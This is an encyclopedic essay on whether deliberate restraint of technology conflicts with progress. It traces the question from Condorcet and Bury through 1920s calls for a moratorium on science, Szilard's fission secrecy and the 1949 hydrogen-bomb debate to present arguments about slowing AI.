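# Whether restraint on technological development is compatible with progress

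## The meanings of progress and restraint

Restraint on technology is any deliberate decision to prohibit, suspend, slow or limit a technology's development. Governments, companies and scientists have all practised it, and people have argued for about a century over whether it goes against progress. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design both the atomic bomb and early computers, called the prohibition of technology "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still quote this objection. Whether he was right depends in part on what progress and restraint mean, and people on both sides have used the two words loosely.

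### Two senses of progress

Progress can mean growth in knowledge and tools, in which case a faster computer, a new vaccine and a more destructive bomb all count. It can also mean improvement in people's lives, in which case the vaccine counts if it keeps people well, and the bomb probably does not count. The two kinds of progress often occur together, as they have for long stretches in medicine, but neither implies the other by definition.

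*The Idea of Progress* (1920), J. B. Bury's standard older history of the idea, uses "progress" in the second sense. Bury defined the idea as the belief that "civilisation has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". He considered the growth of knowledge one of the chief conditions of progress in this wider sense, but he treated even its continuation as a hypothesis, since science might some day reach the limits of its instruments or of the human intellect. There was weaker evidence for the further hypothesis that people would also improve morally and socially. Bury thought that nobody could prove or disprove the whole, and that belief in it was an act of faith.

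Bury traces the joining of the two senses to France around 1700. Bernard de Fontenelle, secretary of the Academy of Sciences, and others had argued that knowledge would go on growing. Fontenelle's friend the Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended the argument to society, reasoning that if social evils come from ignorance and prejudice rather than an incurable defect in human beings, more knowledge will cure them. He observed that the mediocre scholars of his day knew twenty times as much as Socrates, but that the most virtuous people were no more virtuous than he had been. To close the gap, Saint-Pierre proposed academies of ethics and politics.

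The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and revolutionary, went further. In his sketch of human history, written in 1793 while he was hiding from Robespierre, he insisted on an "indissoluble union" between the advance of knowledge and that of liberty, virtue and respect for rights. In the closing chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he expected discoveries in the sciences and arts to improve the means of prosperity "as an unavoidable consequence". He also looked forward to equality between nations, growing equality within each of them, and improvement in human faculties. If Condorcet was right, anyone who holds back knowledge also holds back welfare, which largely settles whether restraint is compatible with progress.

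The American cultural historian Leo Marx asked in the title of a 1987 article whether improved technology means progress. In *Technology*, Marx (2010) argued that Condorcet's generation, including Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, had valued inventions as means and measured progress by people's liberation from kings, aristocrats and churches. Franklin turned down a patent on his stove because he thought inventions should serve others. By 1847, the distinction between inventions and progress was fading. At the opening of a stretch of railway in New Hampshire that year, Senator Daniel Webster, who spoke for factory owners and financiers, treated the railway as progress in its own right. Henry Thoreau, then living at Walden Pond, thought such inventions were "improved means to an unimproved end".

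Marx and Bury differ here mostly in emphasis. Condorcet believed that knowledge would always bring improvement, but he measured progress by the improvement. Someone who shares his goal but doubts that knowledge always brings improvement has no reason to object to restraint as such. That causal claim has lost most of its defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, philosophers now tend to think that progress is possible but not assured, and that it is local and uneven where it happens. Some of them count norms of fairness and institutions of peace as "social technology", which people developed to solve the problems of living together. On that view, a treaty that limits a weapon may itself be progress.

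Bury also pointed out that progress takes time, a condition that later writers on restraint could have used more. If people had good cause to think that the earth would be uninhabitable by the year 2000 or 2100, he wrote, the doctrine of progress would lose its meaning. He was thinking of the stability of the solar system, and astronomy reassured him, but the condition applies equally to dangers that people create. A believer in progress as Bury defined it therefore has a reason to refuse a technology that could end human history, provided that the danger is real and refusing would avert it.

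### "We can't prevent progress"

People still confuse the two senses of "progress" in the debate over AI, where opponents of slowing down often say that nobody can prevent progress. In 2026, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that people who use this slogan call every increase in information and tools "progress", and so presume that the increase is good before anyone has discussed it. In her view, they also make the wish to avoid a technology sound backward, when the question was only whether avoiding it is feasible.

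Grace argues that the slogan is false whether "progress" means things getting better or the development of tools. People have been able to stop things from getting better since at least the collapse of the Bronze Age civilisations, and they would do so again if they built machines that destroyed humanity. For tools, her main example is drug regulation, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearly slows the pharmaceutical industry. Someone might reply that the FDA only aims for drugs to arrive as fast as they safely can, not to slow them down. Grace accepts that description and says she would be content with the same for AI.

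She was also puzzled about what would make it impossible to slow a technology down. Funding, the cost of inputs and regulation all seem to affect how fast a technology develops. Hardly anyone doubts that money can speed one up, so why couldn't the same factors slow one down? If the claim is only that nobody can stop a technology completely, then slowing it a great deal may be enough.

The drug example is good evidence that a state can slow a rich industry for decades against its commercial interest. It is weaker evidence about technologies that rivals want for power. A country that approves a heart drug two years late does not thereby fall behind its enemies. One of the readers who replied to Grace pressed on roughly this point. He or she granted that societies have stopped some technologies, but argued that stopping superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual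 tasks) would mean meeting three difficulties at once:

- acting before there is a scientific consensus or a disaster to point to, when the danger carries little political weight;
- accepting large and concrete economic costs;
- coordinating quickly across the whole world.

No past case, on this view, combined them. The thalidomide scandal and the nuclear meltdowns, for instance, gave people something to see.

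Another reader answered that a missing consensus is only a state of opinion, which arguments and events can change, so it doesn't show that restraint will never come. The same reader distinguished forgoing new gains from damaging the existing economy. Nobody was proposing to take away today's AI models, and societies have often forgone gains. These are fair replies, but they don't remove the need for worldwide coordination. Grace's best example of restraint without it is the genetic modification of human beings. Countries have barely pursued this, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. However, its benefits would take a generation to arrive, and a government tempted by AI can expect benefits much sooner.

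One reader raised a different objection, that slowing AI has value only if it does not also slow work on AI safety. The reader had no faith that the US government could slow AI without slowing safety work. Someone can doubt for this reason that restraint would help and still agree with Grace that it is possible. Grace had earlier complained, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that even people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it, while some of them took seriously the plan of designing a perfectly good superintelligence.

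### Forms of restraint

What people propose under the name of restraint varies a good deal, and a sound argument against one form can fail against another.

A *prohibition* bans the development of a technology, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. Many countries, for example, ban the cloning of human beings. A *moratorium* is a temporary halt, voluntary or legal, usually to allow time for study or for writing rules. In 1974 biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which involved splicing genes from one organism into another. They later resumed the work under guidelines that ruled out some experiments.

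*Pacing* means slowing the rate of improvement without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The word comes from the AI debate of 2026. That September, after a leading researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", where the frontier means the most capable models at a given time (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Opposition followed at once, including from China and from business figures such as Ravi Kumar S, who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026).

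*Relinquishment* is the computer scientist Bill Joy's word for choosing not to develop technologies judged too dangerous. In 2000 he proposed it for molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves, among other technologies. A laboratory or a whole profession can relinquish a line of work without a law. *Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, a government might fund vaccines that can be redesigned in weeks while delaying experiments that make viruses more contagious.

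Forms of restraint differ in how much of a technology's benefit they delay or prevent. A one-year moratorium delays the benefits by about a year, whereas a permanent prohibition forfeits all of them. Differential development may not lower the overall rate of invention at all. Von Neumann was writing about prohibition, so a reader could accept his entire objection and still favour pacing.

### Three ways to be contrary to progress

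Someone who says that restraint is contrary to progress may mean that restraint is impossible, that it would leave people worse off, or that it conflicts with the values of a modern society. People commonly make these three separate claims together, but evidence for one often does not support another.

The general form of the feasibility claim is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies cannot choose otherwise. The term also has an older meaning, the view that machines shape societies. *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner, starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. Only determinism in the first sense rules out restraint, because one can accept Marx's remark and still think that people decide which mills to build.

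Whether determinism is true is also a separate question from whether people believe it, as a review of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* makes clear. Many nineteenth-century Americans held the belief as an article of faith, usually under the name of Progress. Leo Marx thought that the word "technology", which became popular only in the 1930s, encourages the belief because it lets people treat a great variety of tools and organisations as a single agent acting by itself. Believing in determinism can have some of the same effects as determinism itself would, because officials who are sure that a technology is coming anyway will not put much effort into stopping it.

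Testing the feasibility claim requires a record of past attempts at restraint that shows who wanted the technology, who stood to gain by cheating, and whether anyone could catch them. A single case in which people held back something they badly wanted refutes the claim that such restraint is never feasible, but it doesn't show that people can hold back AI. Judging that requires comparing the cases in detail.

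The welfare claim requires different evidence, namely estimates of the benefits that restraint would delay or forfeit, the harms it would avert, and the likelihood of each. It also requires a decision about whose welfare counts, because restraint may deprive some people of a medicine today and spare others a disaster in a century. *Dual use*, the property of a technique that serves both useful and harmful ends, makes these estimates hard. Useful and harmful applications seldom come from separate techniques, so preventing the harms usually means forfeiting some benefits. Von Neumann expected nuclear reactors to become a competitive source of electricity, and noted that for most of their short history engineers had built them mainly to make plutonium. He held that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, but that their consequences tend to increase instability.

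The evidence for the values claim is what a society prizes, along with some argument that it is right to do so. Modern societies prize free inquiry, which a ban on research violates. They also prize safety and ask for consent from people whom an experiment puts at risk. Bury called the duty to future generations a direct corollary of the idea of progress. A person who wants to restrain a technology for the sake of those generations is therefore appealing to the same set of values as a person who wants to continue developing it.

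Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the feasibility claim is true of malicious software. It serves no modern value and people would be better off without it, but governments that outlaw it have not managed to stop its development. The welfare claim may be the only true one for vaccines against strep A, one of Grace's examples. The FDA barred human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, so the ban was feasible, and it served the modern aim of protecting trial subjects. But strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, so the ban may well have left people worse off, though how much worse depends on how soon a vaccine would have worked, which nobody knows. If a government manages to keep secret a paper explaining how to make a virus more contagious, the restraint is feasible and makes people safer, but it goes against the scientific norm of open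 publication.

The claims are connected in one respect. A restraint that offends widely held values will find few supporters, which makes it hard to impose. Von Neumann reasoned this way when he called prohibition contrary to the ethos of the age and added that it was hard to imagine anyone imposing it successfully. The inference is reasonable, but an ethos can change, so anyone who relies on the inference has to show that people still hold those values strongly enough to defeat the restraint.

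## Calls for a pause in science, 1923 to 1939

People argued about restraining science for about thirty years before von Neumann wrote about prohibiting technology. Much of this argument began with the First World War, for which chemists had made poison gas and engineers had built tanks and bombers. Many people concluded that knowledge had grown faster than the wisdom to use it.

### Daedalus and Icarus

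J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biochemist who had served in the First World War, asked in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) whether there was any hope of stopping scientific research. He had first read the essay to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923. He thought a sufficiently universal protest could still stop research, noting that it was a very recent activity and that public opinion had made it practically impossible in the Middle Ages. But he didn't expect this to happen, because capitalists would protect scientists for the profits they brought, competing nations would hardly give up the advantages of research even if wars largely ceased, and the British Labour Party had put the fostering of research in its programme.

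Haldane held that people could stop science and predicted only that their interests would keep them from doing so, which is not technological determinism. He also complained in passing that British legislation hampered medical research, so he knew of at least one restraint that a rich capitalist country had kept in place.

Haldane expected the greatest shocks to come from biology. He imagined that scientists would grow the first child outside the womb in 1951, and that 150 years after his lecture women would bear fewer than 30 per cent of Britain's children. He thought this technique would be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes, so morals would have to change. He thought they would have to change in other ways too, because an increase in human power can make a formerly good action bad, as improved weapons had done with patriotism.

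He then considered the objection that man armed with science is like "a baby with a box of matches". He answered that science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without effect, but modern weapons had forced governments to set up the League of Nations. He thought it might take another world war or two to convert the majority. If such a war ruined the chance of a world state, humanity would probably get another in a couple of thousand years, a negligible period to a geologist.

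The argument depends on someone surviving to learn the lesson. Haldane himself had described three Europeans in India watching a new star, and had wondered whether it was an inhabited world that had blown itself up in "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity". The inhabitants of that world would not have survived to learn from their mistake. Haldane admitted that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers, but he did not see this as a reason to hold any of them back.

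The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), named after the son of Daedalus, who flew too high and fell. Russell wrote that long experience of statesmen had made him fear they would use science to strengthen dominant groups rather than to make people happy. He argued that science lets people satisfy their desires more fully without improving those desires. Dogs overeat because they inherited their appetite from wolves, for whom food was scarce. Similarly, he argued, humans inherited instincts of rivalry that industry had made far more dangerous. He thought people had used the gains in productivity first to support a larger population, then for comfort, and finally for war.

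Haldane and Russell agreed that morals and politics lagged behind science. Haldane thought the danger itself would force people to catch up. Russell doubted this because railways, telegraphs and a mass press also strengthened the governments that benefited from rivalry. He did not trust scientific remedies either, because average officials would administer them. He predicted, for example, that a state with the right to sterilise the feeble-minded would in time count opposition to the government as proof of imbecility. He also thought that physiologists who discovered an injection that made rulers kind would use it only if they were already kind themselves. Otherwise, they would prefer to earn titles by injecting recruits with ferocity.

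Russell concluded that science was at present doing harm, but he did not propose to halt it. His one solid hope was a world government, which he expected a single group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force, and he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. He gave no reason for passing over restraint, but one follows from his view that nations compete for markets and raw materials by force of arms. In such a world, a nation that closed its laboratories would be at the mercy of the others.

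### The Bishop of Ripon's ten-year holiday

In 1927, Arthur Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, proposed a halt to research in physics and chemistry. He was preaching the customary Sunday sermon at the Leeds meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which held a large annual meeting for scientists and the public. *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes* (Collins, 1978) quotes the main passage from *The Times*. Burroughs said that some of his hearers might lynch him for it, then suggested that "the sum of human happiness" outside science need not fall if "every physical and chemical laboratory were closed" for ten years. He said the energy spent in them could go into "recovering the lost art of getting on together" and finding out how to make both ends meet.

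His proposed moratorium exempted all physiological research, according to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927). Presumably he had medicine in mind, but the exemption would have allowed much of the work that Haldane expected to upset morals the most.

As Collins reads the sermon, Burroughs complained that science had succeeded too well and was changing society faster than people could change themselves. He did not call science false or wicked. *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927), a report in the Auckland *Sun*, says he added that people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. He told the *Evening Standard* afterwards that "we cannot get on" without a change of mind in man. His proposal is open to practical objections. He gave no reason to think that ten years would be enough, people trained in chemistry may not be good at making peace,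 and closing the laboratories would not have removed the existing bombers and gas shells.

Many of the Bishop's critics were responding to a supposed attack on Darwinism. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had opened the meeting with a defence of Darwin's account of human descent, and newspapers conflated his address with the sermon. *No Rest* (Sun, Auckland, 1927) reported that the Bishop had condemned Keith's speech on the origin of man. Keith thought so too and called the sermon a bitter attack on his address. But The Spectator read the wording carefully and found no mention of Darwinism. A Dominican who preached in the city's Catholic cathedral had called Keith's address "cheap philosophy", which may have added to the confusion.

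Keith's answer to the proposal itself was that scientists "cannot rest", because nothing can. This is a weak argument, because the evolution of living things doesn't imply that a laboratory has to stay open. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge, whom the Auckland *Sun* presented as the scientists' spokesman, defended evolution to an audience of 2,000 miners and other workers, though Burroughs had not questioned it. Lodge also said, according to Time's *At Leeds*, that the Bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going at forty miles an hour. That is a fair point against anyone who fears each new machine, but Burroughs was asking for time to adjust, and people had several decades to get used to fast trains.

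*Time* also quoted a comment in the *New York Times* that the Bishop "can hardly have been serious". Collins attributes the comment to *The Times* of London. Burroughs more or less agreed with it. In 1930 he wrote to the American physicist Robert Millikan that he had made the remark "with a broad smile", and that the context should have shown even a journalist how he meant it.

Scientists still went on answering the bishop for years. Collins found that from 1927 the Association's president was almost obliged to spend part of the annual address assuring the public that science was good for it. The historian Carroll Pursell, whose study of the idea of a research moratorium covers 1927 to 1937, suggested in a passage Collins quotes that scientists either vastly overestimated the support for a moratorium or saw some advantage in "beating a dead horse". Both explanations are plausible. Research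 was coming to depend on public money, and arguing against a bishop who wanted to close the laboratories could help scientists make the case for more funding.

### Machines and unemployment

After the crash of 1929, preachers and other humanist writers revived the Bishop's moratorium. It got more attention than it had in the 1920s because people were now worried about their jobs, and not, as Burroughs had been, about how people treated one another. Many Americans, according to the historian Kevles in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* (1978), began to ask whether machines destroyed more jobs than they created. The economic critic Stuart Chase said that talking pictures had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work, and critics of the telephone company AT&T said that its dial telephones were doing the same to thousands of operators. G. K. Chesterton, arguing for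 the moratorium, wrote that nothing was wrong with electricity except that modern man was not a god who holds the thunderbolts but "a savage who is struck by lightning".

Official bodies took up the milder idea of changing the pace of invention. President Hoover's committee on social trends warned in 1933 of "grave maladjustments" without "a speeding up of social invention or a slowing down of mechanical invention". By social invention it meant new institutions and practices. Only slowing mechanical invention would be a restraint on technology.

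Unemployment in Britain reached nearly three million in January 1933. In his 1932 presidential address, the engineer Sir Alfred Ewing admitted that mass production had taken work from many people and the joy of craftsmanship from others. He could not name a remedy, but he could not believe that people should stop inventing. His successor, the biochemist Sir Frederick Gowland Hopkins, replied that nobody could or should stop machines from replacing human labour, and that "Money versus Man" was a bigger threat than the machine.

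Josiah Stamp, an economist who headed one of Britain's main railway companies, analysed the pace of change in *The Impact of Science upon Society*, his 1936 presidential address to the Association. He argued that an economy can absorb an invention fairly smoothly if it spreads no faster than old equipment wears out and old workers retire. If it spreads faster, owners scrap machines that still work, and middle-aged workers' skills lose their value. Stamp's remedy was to study society as hard as scientists had studied matter. Economists could test his version of the Bishop's complaint industry by industry, and it did not require closing any laboratories.

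The American physicists were more optimistic. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Millikan replied that science creates jobs. They said research had created whole industries, such as electrical equipment and radio, and would create more.

Labour leaders did not altogether deny this. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, granted that workers displaced by machines in the 1920s could find places in new industries, but he complained that there were now no new industries to take them. The disagreement was therefore largely about timing. On Green's own account, a moratorium on invention looks like a poor remedy, because it would have left the dial telephones in place and delayed the industries he was waiting for. But a telephone operator who lost her job in 1932 got little help from an industry that might hire someone else in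 1940. Compton and Millikan had a good case against stopping invention, but it did not answer Stamp's question about who is harmed by rapid change. It also did not address the Bishop's original worry, since a country can have full employment and still be unable to get on with its neighbours.

### Redirecting research

The Depression held back research far more than any sermon did. Kevles reports that by 1933 General Electric had dismissed about half of its laboratory staff, AT&T almost 40 per cent, and the federal Bureau of Standards nearly half of its technical staff. These cuts were mostly made to save money rather than to restrain research, but they bear on Burroughs's assumption that energy withdrawn from laboratories would go into human relations. Physicists who lost their posts looked for new ones. As early as 1931, one physicist thought that the spring meeting of the American Physical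 Society looked more like an employment agency than a scientific gathering.

The Rockefeller Foundation, which had been a major patron of American physics, adopted a policy closer to the Bishop's plan. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, argued in 1933 that people had learned to control inanimate forces much better than living ones, and that human welfare now depended on a new biology and a new psychology. The trustees agreed and moved the Foundation's main support to selected areas of biology and the social sciences, making physics and chemistry eligible only where they bore on biological problems. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who became the Foundation's president in 1936, had been troubled since 1919 by the chemist Frederick Soddy's warning that science, once it commanded atomic power, would soon destroy mankind unless people learned to direct it. He explained the policy in nearly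 the same terms as Burroughs, as a response to the growing belief that the physical sciences had outstripped "Man's capacity to absorb them".

The policy mildly restrained physics, but the foundation could not control how fast the field advanced because physicists had other sources of funding. Millikan could get no Rockefeller money for his work on cosmic rays, while a biologist at the same institute got ample help for genetics. But as the economy recovered, businesses hired more physicists, and nuclear physics attracted support because it might yield atomic energy and radioactive isotopes for medicine.

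Redirecting research also raised Russell's question of who would do the directing. Collins describes a series of BBC talks in 1933 in which the mathematician Hyman Levy, a Marxist, put this question to the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley hoped that scientific method would show society what direction to take. Levy answered that science serves whoever has the power to use it, and that the only scientific question was whose bias it had served in the past and whose it would serve in future.

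By the later 1930s a general holiday for science had little chance of adoption. Sir William Bragg, the president of the Royal Society, called the idea more ridiculous than ever in an address that the *New Zealand Herald* reported in *No Holiday for Science* (1936). He said no nation could risk "such an intellectual disarmament in the face of the world". Haldane had predicted in 1923 that nations would not stop research, and Bragg now advised them not to. With Germany rearming, it was hard to argue that any one country should stop alone.

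Nobody tested whether countries could have paused science together. Jan Smuts, the South African statesman who presided over the British Association in 1931, told it that science "knows no political boundaries". But the Association had refused to invite German scientists until 1926, so an agreement among rival countries to close their laboratories would have needed far more trust than scientists had recently shown one another.

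The proposals for a moratorium had also covered all of physics and chemistry, or invention in general, so their defeat did not show whether scientists could hold back a single dangerous line of work. It was hard to tell in advance which line that would be. The architect Grosvenor Atterbury, who wanted clever people to work on cheap housing, had dismissed studies of relativity and the atomic nucleus as "brilliantly useless". He gave the example of research on the speed at which a neutron enters a nucleus, but by early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus.

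## Physicists and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1939 to 1954

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

If a uranium nucleus also releases neutrons when it splits, they can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could power an electricity station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of this in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain such a reaction. In New York in January 1939, he heard about fission and proposed that physicists in Britain, France and the United States stop publishing results on chain reactions, so that German scientists could not use them. This was a much smaller restraint than the holiday from science proposed by the Bishop of Ripon, since research would continue.

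Most of Szilard's colleagues disliked the idea of keeping fission research secret. According to Physics Today (1976), even scientists who felt strongly responsible for the consequences of their work had traditionally hated secrecy, because they thought science depended on open criticism. Enrico Fermi, who was also studying fission at Columbia University, doubted that a chain reaction would work. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. In March 1939, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, argued against publishing the Columbia measurements. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority.

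Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists discuss the release of neutrons in fission only in private, but Joliot's group published evidence of it in March and an estimate of the number of neutrons in April. Joliot told the Americans that their proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the press had already reported similar work. The Columbia physicists then published too. Within weeks of the April paper, scientists in several countries, including Germany, were writing to their governments about uranium.

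By 1940 Europe was at war and Szilard found more support for secrecy. The Columbia group had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi objected to keeping the figure secret but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. In May Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and then withheld it. Journal editors soon began sending fission papers to a committee of physicists that could delay them. When Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium, for example, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as a book review in Inference recounts.

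The graphite figure was probably the most valuable result they withheld. In Germany Walther Bothe made the same measurement and got a value that was too high, and the German project gave up graphite for heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. However, some German physicists suspected that Bothe's graphite was impure, and the army thought that purifying it would cost too much, so publication might not have changed the decision. The secrecy also unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Katja Grace later studied the episode for MIRI, an AI research institute, which presented her study in *New report* (2015). She concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may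 have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

Szilard did not intend to stop every country from building the bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it. His campaign to restrain publication shows that scientists could do so once they had a common enemy in wartime, but that before then a single laboratory could defeat the attempt by refusing to join.

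### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

After Hiroshima, the American government looked for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race without giving up atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed a committee on the problem in 1946. It relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, shaped the board's ideas more than anyone else.

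The consultants' main difficulty was dual use. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. They rejected the obvious solution, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. If countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to make weapons, and the inspectors would have to guess at the purpose of legal work.

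The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine or running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have made hard to use in weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing the ones on its territory. Inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because a national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants hoped that other countries would have a year or so to respond to a violation.

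The plan restricted who could do dangerous work and left nearly all the peaceful benefits available. It had at least one technical flaw, since the consultants overestimated how well denaturing would work, particularly for plutonium.

The plan failed first for political reasons. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. It was also building its own bomb and did not want foreigners running its mines. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's version in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

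Baruch's additions, which some people blame for the plan's failure, cannot have helped, but even the original plan would have required Stalin to open his country to an international authority while the Americans still had the only bombs. According to *In Any Light*, a history of the hydrogen bomb decision (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer saw by early 1947, earlier than most of his colleagues, that the Soviet attitude made international control impossible.

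### The Super and Teller's letter of 1945

The first atomic bombs split heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb supplies the heat to start the fusion. Deuterium is cheap, so if the method worked, designers could make the explosion larger by adding more.

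During the war Oppenheimer and Fermi had both recommended work on the hydrogen bomb. In September 1945 they sat with Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a government advisory panel that recommended against it. Compton explained that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. He suggested reconsidering in ten years, when an international government might make the work safe or unnecessary.

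Teller disagreed, and wrote to Fermi on 31 October that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only "retard its completion by some years". He called moral opposition a fallacy and thought that international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of what they had to control. This is technological determinism about a single weapon, but Teller granted that restraint could gain years, and Compton wanted ten of them. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone would put the time to good use. The failure of the Baruch plan the next year supports Teller on that point.

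Los Alamos did little on the Super for the next few years. Teller later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months. Galison and Bernstein stress how often the leading scientists changed their minds in this period. Fermi, for example, was urging work on the Super again by early 1947.

### The General Advisory Committee's report

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Physicists had predicted a Soviet bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but most politicians were shocked. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump", meaning an effort on the hydrogen bomb as large as the wartime atomic project if necessary. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied for it in Washington, where Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional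 committee on atomic energy, needed little persuading.

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the Super. It also asked whether the United States would use such a bomb if it had one, and whether each would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

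In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), all eight members wanted more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design for the Super worked, but thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

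None of the members present at the General Advisory Committee's October 1949 meeting would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon and agreed that an all-out commitment would be wrong "at the present moment". Its explosive power was limited only by what a carrier could deliver, and they thought that using it would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They also saw no peaceful use for it. Giving it up would therefore not have deprived anyone of cheaper power or a new medicine, and the welfare case against restraint rested on military security.

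The members differed over how binding the renunciation should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that said "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, that its radioactivity might have global effects, and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They recognized that the Soviet Union might build a Super, but wrote that an American one would not deter it from doing so. If the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought the United States could set an example by refraining and put some limit on the totality of war.

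Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex. They condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The committee's main report describes their position as a commitment conditional on the Soviet response. The pledge needed no inspectors, because nobody could be sure a Super would work without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test. It therefore avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch plan, which was getting the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

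Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both annexes. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, as Fermi and Rabi also believed, it is unclear why a Soviet Super should have released the United States from its pledge. The members also did not explain why most of them had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947 and turned against it only when others demanded a faster programme. Conant's influence partly explains this change. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to him that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon.

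### The Commission's divided advice and Truman's decision

The five members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission agreed on most of the facts. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), they told Truman that the Russians could probably develop the weapon about as quickly as the Americans could. They added that ships could deliver very large bombs, which might make the United States more vulnerable than Russia, and that Supers might add little to the area American forces could destroy by 1956.

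The AEC's commissioners split three to two. Sumner Pike, the physicist Henry Smyth and Lilienthal, who was now the AEC's chairman, advised against developing the Super "at this time". Smyth pointed out that a decision to refrain was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to proceed with the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of Western Europe.

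Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the advisory committee, tried to work out how much the Super would add. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy multiplies the area by only about a hundred. He thought thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well against any realistic target. He estimated that each Super would use material and reactor time that could make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two to three times as much area as atomic bombs of the same total cost.

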